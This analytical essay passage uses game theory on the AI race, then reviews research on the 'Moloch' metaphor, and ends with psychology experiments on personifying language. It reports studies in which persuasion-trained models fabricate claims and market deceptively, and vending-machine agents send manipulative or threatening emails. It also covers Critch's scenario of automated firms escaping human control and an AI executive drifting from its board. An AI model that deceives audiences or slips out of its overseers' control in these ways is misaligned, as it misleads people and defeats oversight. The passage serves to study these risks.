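In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always worth one point more than holding back, but in the stag hunt the company does better to hold back if its rival does. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so the company should hold back whenever *p* is above a half.

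A prisoner's dilemma therefore needs enforcement. A penalty of more than one point would keep both companies from racing if inspectors caught every violation, but it would have to be more than two points if they caught only half. In a stag hunt, assurance is enough without a penalty, because neither company has any reason to race if inspectors can convince each that the other is holding back.

Assurance gets harder to provide as the number of companies grows. Suppose that a company benefits from restraint only if all its rivals hold back too. If rivals decide independently, a company with three of them has to think each is at least 79% likely to hold back for there to be an even chance that all three will. With nine rivals, the figure rises to 93%. Boeree makes a similar point about doping in sport. If a runner thinks that each of 30 opponents has a 5% chance of cheating, there is a 79% chance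 that at least one of them cheats, and the runner can more easily justify cheating too.

In a stag hunt, what people believe about the race can also affect its outcome. Boeree invented a goddess called WinWin as a counterpart to Moloch, who rewards competition only as far as it benefits everyone. She told Waite that she sometimes asks WinWin what to do, and that "to an extent" belief creates reality. This is true in a stag hunt, because each hunter who becomes confident that the others will stay at their posts has a reason to stay too. It would be wishful thinking in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who is sure that the other will cooperate still gains by betraying him.

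Gloomy predictions can come true in the same way. Arjona's headline says that nobody will stop the AI race. If the companies are in a stag hunt, an executive who believes this has a reason to race, and by racing helps make it true. Calling the race Moloch carries the same risk when it persuades people that everyone else is bound to defect.

### Which game are the developers playing?

We can't tell which game describes the AI race just because everyone is racing, since two players can get stuck at one point each in either game. The calls for a slowdown don't settle it either, because in both games the players prefer shared restraint to a shared race and would sign an agreement that reliably held everyone to it. The tools the July statement asked for would also be useful in both, since a government has to detect violations before it can punish them or reassure anyone.

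The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ in what a company would do if it were sure its rivals were holding back. Suppose racing ahead alone would gain it 1 but add some risk of a disaster in which it would lose 20. Racing is then worthwhile only if the added risk is below 5%. A company that puts the risk at 1% is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 10% is in a stag hunt. Either company may race if its rivals already are, because holding back alone would then reduce the danger much less.

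Developers' beliefs about the danger are therefore important evidence. Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for more than three years, said that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives who sound calm in public express fear in private. An executive who expects to die in the disaster can't ignore the damage the way a farmer ignores most of what his waste does to the lake, so these beliefs point towards a stag hunt.

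But fear of AI in general isn't enough. Waite notes that each company may see itself as the only one capable of building a safe superintelligence. An executive who thinks this may be terrified of rivals' models but see little risk in his own, and would keep racing even if everyone else stopped. The possible gain also matters, because the larger it is, the greater the risk must be to make holding back worthwhile. Karpf reports that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

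Support for a general slowdown is somewhat stronger evidence when it comes from a company that is behind than when it comes from the leader, because a slowdown might keep that company behind for longer. The favourable responses from Altman and Musk are therefore some evidence, though they would be stronger if either man had given something up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz's discussion of Amodei's November essay, has a section on voluntary action by Anthropic. Such action is better evidence than an endorsement if it requires the company to give something up while its rivals remain free to race.

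Governments may be playing a different game from the companies. According to Kampmark, Amodei agrees with the US treasury secretary that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Chinese officials could reasonably fear an American lead. If each government would rather lead than share restraint, they are in a prisoner's dilemma that assurances between companies in California won't resolve. An agreement among democracies alone would leave China free to race, and Kampmark thinks all countries should help set the standards, whatever their politics.

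The companies may also disagree about the risk. If one thinks it is small and the rest are frightened, the confident one will race whatever the others promise, and the others will race because it does. The authorities would then need to restrain only the confident company and reassure the others that they had done so. Similarly, at Boeree's concert, an usher who got the people near the front to sit down wouldn't need to threaten anyone behind them.

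## AI research with the figure and without it

Campaigners use Moloch to explain why AI companies race each other. Two Stanford researchers have also used his name for an experiment in which language models learned to win over an audience. Other researchers describe similar dangers without attributing them to a god or any single agent.

### A bargain with an audience

Batu El and James Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked whether training a model to win customers, votes or likes makes it less honest. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source.

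A third model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people, whose sample profiles include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two messages, and every member of the audience commented on them and picked one. In the first method, known as rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model only on the message that most of the audience preferred. In the second, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

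The researchers measured success by having the audience choose between each trained model and its untrained version on new material. They measured harm by having GPT-4o check every message. It checked for disinformation by looking for numbers that weren't in the source, and for deceptive marketing by looking for pitches that recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive business conduct. The marketing check is an indirect test of whether a pitch is true, though human labels agreed with the checker in 18 of 20 sample cases.

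| Headline result | Training run behind the gain | Training run behind the harm | Messages flagged before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70%, 6.97% |
| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66%, 4.79% |

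The gains are percentage points above a tie, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. The harms are relative increases from low starting rates. The first two headlines also combine results from different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points on sales showed a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, not 14.0%.

The 14.0% increase is uncertain because most of it comes from one low count before training. El and Zou ran the checker three times on 1,024 pitches. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's.

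The last headline is much better supported. The checker flagged 16 to 18 of Qwen's posts before training and 48 to 50 afterwards. But after the same training, the share of Llama's social media posts with invented numbers fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

When Liberman wrote about the paper on the blog Language Log, a reader mocked the "spurious precision" of its percentages. A bigger problem is that some of the results didn't hold up when El and Zou repeated everything with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and deceptive marketing still rose, by 19% and 18% on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

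The researchers also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The pitches had therefore become more persuasive to real readers. Participants had no way to check either of the two pitches they saw, so the result doesn't show that people reward lies.

### The missing rival

El and Zou took the name Moloch from Alexander's essay and describe their setting as a competition between two agents. But during training both messages come from the same model, so there is no rival that learns from the model's success or changes its own pitch in response.

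A little arithmetic shows that the harm doesn't need a rival. Suppose that a share *q* of the model's drafts contain an invented detail, and that such a draft beats an honest one with probability *w*. Among the winning drafts, the share with an invented detail is

*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*w*

If *q* is 2% and *w* is three in four, that comes to about 3%. A model trained on the winners will therefore tend to invent more, and a company with no competitors at all could get the same result by asking its customers which of two drafts they liked. (Even if the invented detail always won, the share would only reach about 4%. Qwen's invented numbers nearly tripled, so it probably learned something broader, such as a vivid style in which extra numbers come easily.)

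Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested persuasion with no rival. One model played a prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, another played the juror, and no defence lawyer spoke. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to count. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards conviction. Training raised the number of different misaligned strategies per case, such as misrepresentation and coercion, by more than 25%, and fabricated claims more than quadrupled. With a stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

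So approval alone is enough, and El and Zou's result isn't a coordination failure in the strict sense. It could become one in a market. Imagine two shops that share 100 customers, and suppose that a trained pitch beats an untrained one by 56 to 44. If training costs nothing and both shops train, they are back at 50 customers each. The shops have lost nothing, so they have no reason to want a truce, though their customers now read more falsehoods. Now suppose that training costs each shop as much as it earns from two customers:

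| | Rival doesn't train | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Shop doesn't train | 50 | 44 |
| Shop trains | 54 | 48 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the shops would gladly agree to stop. El and Zou didn't measure any such loss to the sellers. Their introduction describes a different problem, which economists call an externality, where most of the damage falls on the public, outside the deal. The remedy is a penalty on deception whether or not the seller has rivals, since a truce between shops would do nothing about a monopolist.

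Competition may still matter when someone proposes a remedy. Wei and colleagues found that penalising misaligned strategies during training cut the number of such strategies by more than half. But in the smaller of their two main models, the juror's movement towards conviction grew by only 27% with the penalty, compared with about 75% without it. If only one shop trained with the penalty, it could lose customers to a rival that didn't, and Alexander's traps would then be a good description of the situation.

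Studies of competing AI agents have had mixed results. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Although nobody had trained the agents on these contests or told them to deceive, 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. An agent that had recently received such an email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of replying in kind, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15.5%.

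That looks like competitors pushing each other to behave worse, although the link may not be causal. But a race to the bottom should have raised the odds of a misaligned email over time. Instead, the odds fell by about a tenth every 30 days, to roughly a quarter of their original level by the end of the year. Many of the false claims may also have been mistakes, since the agents rarely checked their records before making them. And in *Evolving Deception*, a 2026 study of bidding agents, permission to deceive made the agents lie more often but didn't help them win.

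Li and colleagues compared agents that had rivals with agents that had none, but only on business results. To find out how much rivalry adds to dishonesty, someone would have to train two models against each other and a third alone, all on the same audience.

### The production web

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch tried to describe competition without personifying it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He calls a process "robust" if it tends to recover when someone interferes with one participant, and "agent-agnostic" if its roles can change hands. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, adds that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcomes of such processes better than facts about particular firms do.

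Critch's first example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert that friend alone. The example is more benign than the dangers Critch has in mind, because everyone in the group wants to eat there.

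His main example is a story called "The Production Web", which goes roughly like this:

1. Rival technology companies sell software that recommends profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that don't rely on it fall behind, so the others automate too.
3. The most automated companies trade materials, buildings, power and robot-made parts with each other until they need nothing from outside. They replace nearly all their staff, with generous retirement packages.
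4. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose track of what they are doing.
5. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court any harm. Even their own boards can't tell whether they are serving people or only keeping them quiet.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives don't include human survival. By then they depend on the companies and can't shut them down.
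7. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story in several versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate instead of being left behind. In a much faster one, organizations like MolochDAO, but run by software, take over within about two years. Humanity dies out in every version, and Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which he thinks would lead to the same outcome by another route if one were closed.

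Critch writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether managers or engineers go first, but he keeps the quotation marks and warns readers not to anthropomorphize such processes. He describes the same disaster in two ways, first as one in which many agents each played a part, and then as one in which competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control. The first description suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against harming humanity, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. Critch thinks both are probably necessary.

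The retellings make his meaning clear, but they aren't evidence that the process is robust, because he wrote all the endings. Better evidence would be a real industry in which a leading company withdrew and automation continued at the same pace.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Critch that competition didn't explain most of what happened in the story. He asked why any company would aim to maximise production if its AI systems were doing what shareholders wanted. He argued that an AI chief executive acting in the board's interests would explain the danger to the board and, if oxygen were running out, would try to secure some for the company's owners. Christiano accepted that competition makes companies produce and invest a great deal, but said it doesn't determine what they finally do with the proceeds.

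Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. At first the AI chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The board then notices that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to decide without them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would like all boards to stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement. Critch calls this a bargaining failure, which is close to what Alexander means by Moloch.

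Christiano thought that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a textbook case of misalignment, and that researchers should work on preventing it directly. Critch expected companies to work hard on that problem anyway, for their own benefit, so he preferred that new researchers study how companies and countries could reach agreements.

They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of their income and one owner reinvests 95%, spending the rest on things people value. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the loss is smaller still:

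10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The owner keeps 69% of the original share and is thousands of times richer. Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run. He worried about the early period, when careless companies might overtake careful ones before anyone could stop them.

I find Christiano more convincing about the story as written. Critch says that the companies' objective "could loosely be described" as maximising production, and Christiano asked who gave them that objective. Critch's later account of the board meetings is a better story, because in it people give up control one decision at a time. Whether this would happen depends on how much the meetings slow a company down. If they slow it by 1%, most companies could keep holding them, but a company that needs a week to approve what its rivals do in a second probably couldn't.

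Another reader objected that a few governments have enough wealth and force to restrain their companies, and would do so if trustworthy AI advisers told them everyone was about to die. Critch still put the chance of extinction through a race to the bottom between cultures at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a single power taking over the world.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also describes a disaster that nobody plans, but it starts by explaining why society works tolerably well for people now. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly, though less obviously, because economies and governments need their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

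If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that second protection weakens. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to those that don't. The effects can reinforce each other, as companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, then grow richer under the new laws.

People could lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share paid to workers falls from 60% to 6%. Workers receive as much as before but have a tenth of their former influence as customers. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

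The paper's account doesn't require AI systems to conspire or their abilities to jump suddenly, and it doesn't depend entirely on competition. A dictator with no rivals could replace soldiers and tax collectors with machines and then have less need to keep the population content. Kulveit and colleagues treat dependence on human labour and pressure from competitors as separate causes, so readers can ask which one is at work. A reader who attributed the whole process to Moloch would probably think only of the competition.

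### What the plain descriptions gain and lose

The Old Bailey experiment gives good reason to doubt that a seller without competitors would stay honest, though the name "Moloch's Bargain" would lead someone who knows Alexander's essay to expect it. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, stated the finding plainly in a headline that also covers the monopolist, *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*. The agentless accounts also suggest things to check. If Critch is right, shutting down one company should barely slow automation. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that depend less on taxing workers should become less responsive to them. Oil states might offer a rough comparison, though they differ from other countries in many ways.

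The word "bargain" also wrongly implies that someone offered Llama a deal and that Llama accepted it. Wording that names no agent can mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting that nobody decides anything. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional. That may be true of the final outcome, but a company that lobbies against limits on AI does so on purpose. Someone who reads only about "pressures" could excuse the company's executives as easily as someone who blames Moloch.

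El and Zou recommend stronger governance, better checks during training, and incentives that make organizations pay for the harm they cause. These are sensible remedies, and none of them relies on the figure of Moloch. Critch's pair of descriptions is more useful than either a god or a process alone, because it leaves room for both fixing the AI systems and changing the competition. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to slow the loss of human influence but admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

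Plain descriptions take longer than naming a figure such as Moloch. Critch uses 27 words to state how competitive pressure destroys humanity, and several pages to explain it. He says the production web reminded more than one of his peers of Moloch, which suggests that the older name was easier to remember than the term "robust agent-agnostic process".

But a short name doesn't have to personify anything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "gradual disempowerment" for a whole class of scenarios, which it criticises. The phrase's weakness is that it describes the result, people slowly losing power, but not the cause. Someone who had heard only "Moloch" might at least guess that competition was responsible, though that guess would be wrong for El and Zou's experiment.

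## Experiments on whether personifying words mislead readers

Critics of Moloch and Azathoth worry that readers will take the personifications too literally. Psychologists have tested for this effect with milder language, such as stories in which animals want to evolve and market reports in which share prices climb. In most of these experiments, people read different descriptions of the same events and then answer the same questions, so any consistent difference in their answers should come from the wording.

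### Animals that want to change

Darwin and Wallace argued about whether the term "natural selection" made readers imagine someone choosing. In *Anthropomorphizing Science*, Legare, Lane and Evans (2013) studied a similar question with 88 children aged five to twelve. They used three kinds of story about how animals had changed: one described what the animals wanted, one described what they needed to survive, and one explained the change by natural selection. They then looked at which evolutionary ideas the children accepted and used.

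Children were least likely to interpret the change accurately after the stories about wants. The stories about needs worked about as well as those about natural selection. This is surprising because needing a longer beak doesn't produce one. Legare and colleagues think that talk of needs could be a stepping stone to the correct explanation. If so, talk of purposes may do little harm unless it also implies a mind.

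The sample was small for such a wide range of ages. If each child heard only one kind of story, about 29 children heard each kind. The stories about wants personified the animals, whereas Azathoth personifies evolution itself, and a child who thinks birds wished themselves longer beaks has made a different mistake from an adult who thinks evolution has a plan.

In *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, Kampourakis (2020) also defends some talk of purposes. He argues that explaining a feature by what it does is part of any explanation by natural selection, and that the real problem is people's habit of seeing nature as designed. "The beetles are brown because brown hides them from birds" is correct if it means that brown beetles left more offspring because they were hidden from birds, but wrong if it means that something made them brown to protect them.

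Some education researchers now aim to make students aware of such intuitions rather than to eliminate them. NARST's *Students’ knowledge and awareness of intuitions support scientific understanding of evolution* describes a 2024 classroom study that takes this approach. It makes sense to say that someone walked into the kitchen to get a glass of water, but not that elephants "grew longer trunks to reach food". Students tend to keep intuitions of the second kind even after science lessons.

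*The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* says Dawkins's phrase "the blind watchmaker" suits this approach because it keeps the idea of a goal while removing the forethought. Yudkowsky's blind idiot god does the same. But a reader might remember the watchmaker or the god and forget the blindness, and we would need an experiment to find out how often that happens.

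### Prices that climb

Share prices suit such experiments because a rise today barely helps predict whether they will rise or fall tomorrow. Anyone who expects a trend to continue because of how a commentator described it is therefore making a mistake.

Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, showed Cornell undergraduates six days of prices for the Nasdaq share index, each with a television commentator's description. Some students read agent wording, which presents the index as acting, as in "the Nasdaq climbed higher". Others read object wording, which presents it as a thing that outside forces move, as in "the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff". A third group read plain descriptions. The students predicted the next day's closing price on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher), where 4 meant no change. These are the average predictions of those who saw the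 prices on a chart:

| Wording | After a rise | After a fall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 4.73 | 3.22 | 1.51 |
| Object | 4.28 | 3.73 | 0.55 |
| Plain | 4.37 | 3.95 | 0.42 |

Every group expected trends to continue, but agent wording made the expectation about three times as strong. Among students who saw the same prices as a table of numbers, the differences were much closer together, at 1.05, 0.75 and 0.93.

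The students may have thought that a commentator who said "climbed" expected the rise to continue, and trusted his judgment. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they pictured the index as a living thing. Agent wording affected what students thought the commentator expected even more than it affected their own predictions. When Morris and colleagues controlled for what students thought the commentator expected, the wording had no significant further effect on the students' predictions.

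The researchers reply that trust in the commentator would have the same effect with a chart or a table, while a moving line on a chart makes it easier to imagine an agent. But the difference between chart and table wasn't statistically significant for the students' own predictions. The sample size is also unclear, because the article gives it as 64 but the reported degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of participants, would fit 108.

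The simpler explanation could also apply to Moloch. Readers who come away from Alexander's essay expecting every race to end badly may have imagined a demon who never gives up, or may just have noticed Alexander's pessimism. Removing the demon from the essay would help only in the first case.

Morris and colleagues also collected 1,454 descriptions of share indices from a CNBC evening programme in the first half of 2000. A coder classed 569 as agent metaphors and 433 as object metaphors. Commentators used agent metaphors more when prices had risen and object metaphors more when prices had fallen. The researchers suggest that this may encourage investors to read more into rises than into falls.

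The article ends with Mr. Market, a figure much closer to Moloch. The investor Benjamin Graham told readers to imagine him as a manic-depressive salesman who comes to the door every day and offers to sell them a company, some days for far more than it is worth and other days for far less. Graham seems to have expected people to personify the market anyway, so he gave them a person whose mood today doesn't predict his mood tomorrow. Morris and colleagues didn't test whether this works. If it does, Graham's readers should be less likely than readers of a plain description to expect a trend to continue, which is the opposite of the effect "climbed" had.

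### Crime as a beast

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy compare an animal metaphor with a disease metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others suggested reforms, such as better schools.

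The comparison between a beast and a virus resembles one between a villain and a process, because only the beast hunts its victims. But crime is a poor stand-in for a coordination failure, because there really are criminals to catch.

In a second experiment, with 253 people, changing the single word "beast" to "virus" produced almost the same gap. Very few participants in either experiment thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime figures. When other participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that used neither word, the two groups answered alike, so thinking about the word wasn't enough to produce the gap.

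Neither of the experiments that found a gap included a plain description, so they couldn't show whether the beast had made people harsher or the virus had made them milder. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, therefore added a version that began "Crime is a problem". They also tried removing later phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that might keep either image in the reader's mind. They found no effect of the metaphor in four experiments, one with Dutch participants and three with Americans. In the two that measured opinions before and after reading, people moved towards enforcement whichever word they had read. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026 participants.

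Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, answered that the result depended on how researchers classified one policy, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled their own new data with data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment. When they counted the policy as enforcement, the virus metaphor seemed to make people harsher. When they counted it as reform, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose enforcement, as the original theory predicts. The new ratings justify the change, but the result is fragile because it reverses when one answer is reclassified.

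Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran an experiment without the neighbourhood watch option, leaving only street patrols and education reform. Patrols were preferred by 61.0% of beast readers and 53.4% of virus readers. They report this result as statistically significant, but they tested whether more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor. More people had read the beast version, and most people preferred patrols whichever version they read, so slightly more than half of the answers would have matched even if the metaphor had no effect. Comparing the two groups directly, using numbers calculated from the reported percentages, gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

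| Experiment | Participants | Enforcement after "beast" | After "virus" | After "problem" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% | – |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% | – |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment | 1,026 | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% | – |

The figures for Steen and colleagues use each person's first choice and count neighbourhood watch as enforcement.

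*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) was inconclusive. Its 115 participants, mostly students, suggested their own measures. Those who read the beast metaphor leaned more towards enforcement, but the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which ignores differences opposite to the expected direction. That analysis also left out the 26% of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When the researchers included those answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

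If the metaphor affects policy preferences, the effect is probably much smaller than the 18 points found in the first experiment. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the effect as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. But in the two-policy experiment of 2015, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats preferred patrols, and this gap was nearly three times as large as the gap between the metaphors.

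### From a passing word to a named god

None of these experiments tests Moloch or Azathoth, and none concerns competition between AI companies. Their results may not apply to these gods, because most of the experiments use a personifying word or two in a short text, while Alexander and Yudkowsky introduce their gods explicitly and explain them at length.

A god could mislead readers less than a verb such as "climb" because it is openly figurative. Readers rarely stop to consider whether a stock index can climb, but they know that a Carthaginian demon in an economics essay is a figure of speech. Morris and colleagues cite earlier research in which people suppressed a metaphor's literal meaning once they knew that the language was figurative. However, knowing about a metaphor may not be enough to prevent its influence. In the later crime experiments, people who remembered whether they had read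 "beast" or "virus" were as likely to choose a matching policy as people who had forgotten.

Saying that a process is like an agent may also affect readers less than saying that it is one. Christmann and Göhring gave half their participants a simile, in which crime was *like* a beast or a virus. Answers differed detectably between the two metaphors but not between the two similes. Each comparison rested on only about 40 clear answers, so the evidence is weak. If similes do have less effect, Yudkowsky's remark that evolution would be Azathoth if it were a god should mislead fewer people than the statement that Moloch designed the game.

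Where the metaphor appears might also matter. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky put it in the first sentence of the report, it changed which aspect of the crime problem people wanted to investigate, but it had no effect in another experiment where they put it in the last sentence. They think an early metaphor shapes how people understand everything that follows. Alexander introduces Moloch before his fourteen traps, while Azathoth appears only near the end of Yudkowsky's first essay about him, after the explanation of selection.

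Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review research on how wording affects judgment. They conclude that wording can have powerful effects but that these are "not inevitable", since people can always describe an issue to themselves in another way. A long essay gives readers more chances to do this than a headline does.

### A test with the fish farms

Alexander's polluted lake would make a good test of Moloch, because its numbers provide correct answers to many of the questions. Researchers could give each participant one of four versions of the story, all with the same farms, prices and profits:

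| Version | How it describes the problem |
|---|---|
| Plain | Each farmer earns more by switching off his filter, whatever the others do |
| Whirlpool | The same explanation, with the farms caught in a whirlpool |
| Moloch explained | The same explanation, with the name Moloch and a statement that nobody directs the process |
| Moloch alone | Moloch wants the lake, with the numbers but no explanation |

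Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected to using "Crime is a problem" as a neutral description, arguing that replacing a metaphor with a plain word also changes how vivid and alarming the text is. The whirlpool version addresses this objection because a whirlpool is vivid but has no aims. If the whirlpool and the explained Moloch changed people's answers in the same way, vividness would be the likely cause. Comparing the two Moloch versions would show whether the explanation reduces the effect of the personification on readers' answers.

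To test readers' predictions, the researchers could ask what happens if the price of running a filter falls from $300 to 50 cents. Selfish farmers would switch their filters on, but someone who imagines a demon bent on ruining the lake would probably expect the filters to stay off. The researchers could also ask what happens if Steve, the first farmer to switch off his filter, sells his farm to a stranger. The stranger has the same $299 to gain, so nothing should change.

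To measure blame, researchers could ask participants whether anyone intended the pollution, then have them divide 100 points of responsibility between Steve, the other farmers and the lack of an enforceable rule. The correct answer to the first question is no. If Alexander is right that the demon "throws into relief" the absence of an agent, people who read the explained Moloch version should answer correctly more often than people who read the plain one. There is no correct way to divide the points, but comparing the divisions would show whether Moloch makes people blame Steve less.

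A second story could test whether personifying words lead readers to excuse too much. A single factory owner dumps waste in a lake because it is cheap, and would oppose any rule against it. The owner isn't caught in a coordination failure, so readers who still say the owner had no choice are applying the idea where it doesn't fit.

When asked for a remedy, participants should first write their own suggestions, then choose from a list. A $300 fine for running without a filter would work, but a $200 fine would still leave each farmer $99 better off without one, and punishing Steve alone would not change anyone else's incentives. The researchers should decide how to score every answer before collecting any, to avoid another dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch. They should also repeat some of the questions a week later, since a memorable name is supposed to help people recall the idea.

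The experiment would need about 660 people for each version, or 2,640 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 61.0% and 53.4%. About 110 people for each version would be enough if the effect were as large as in the first crime experiment.

A similar experiment could compare a plain account of selection with one about Mother Nature and one about Azathoth. It should include questions with unpleasant correct answers, such as how elderly elephants die, and questions with pleasant ones, such as what happens when farmers breed from the most productive cages of hens. Readers' mistakes would show whether each figure biases them towards the outcome it suggests.
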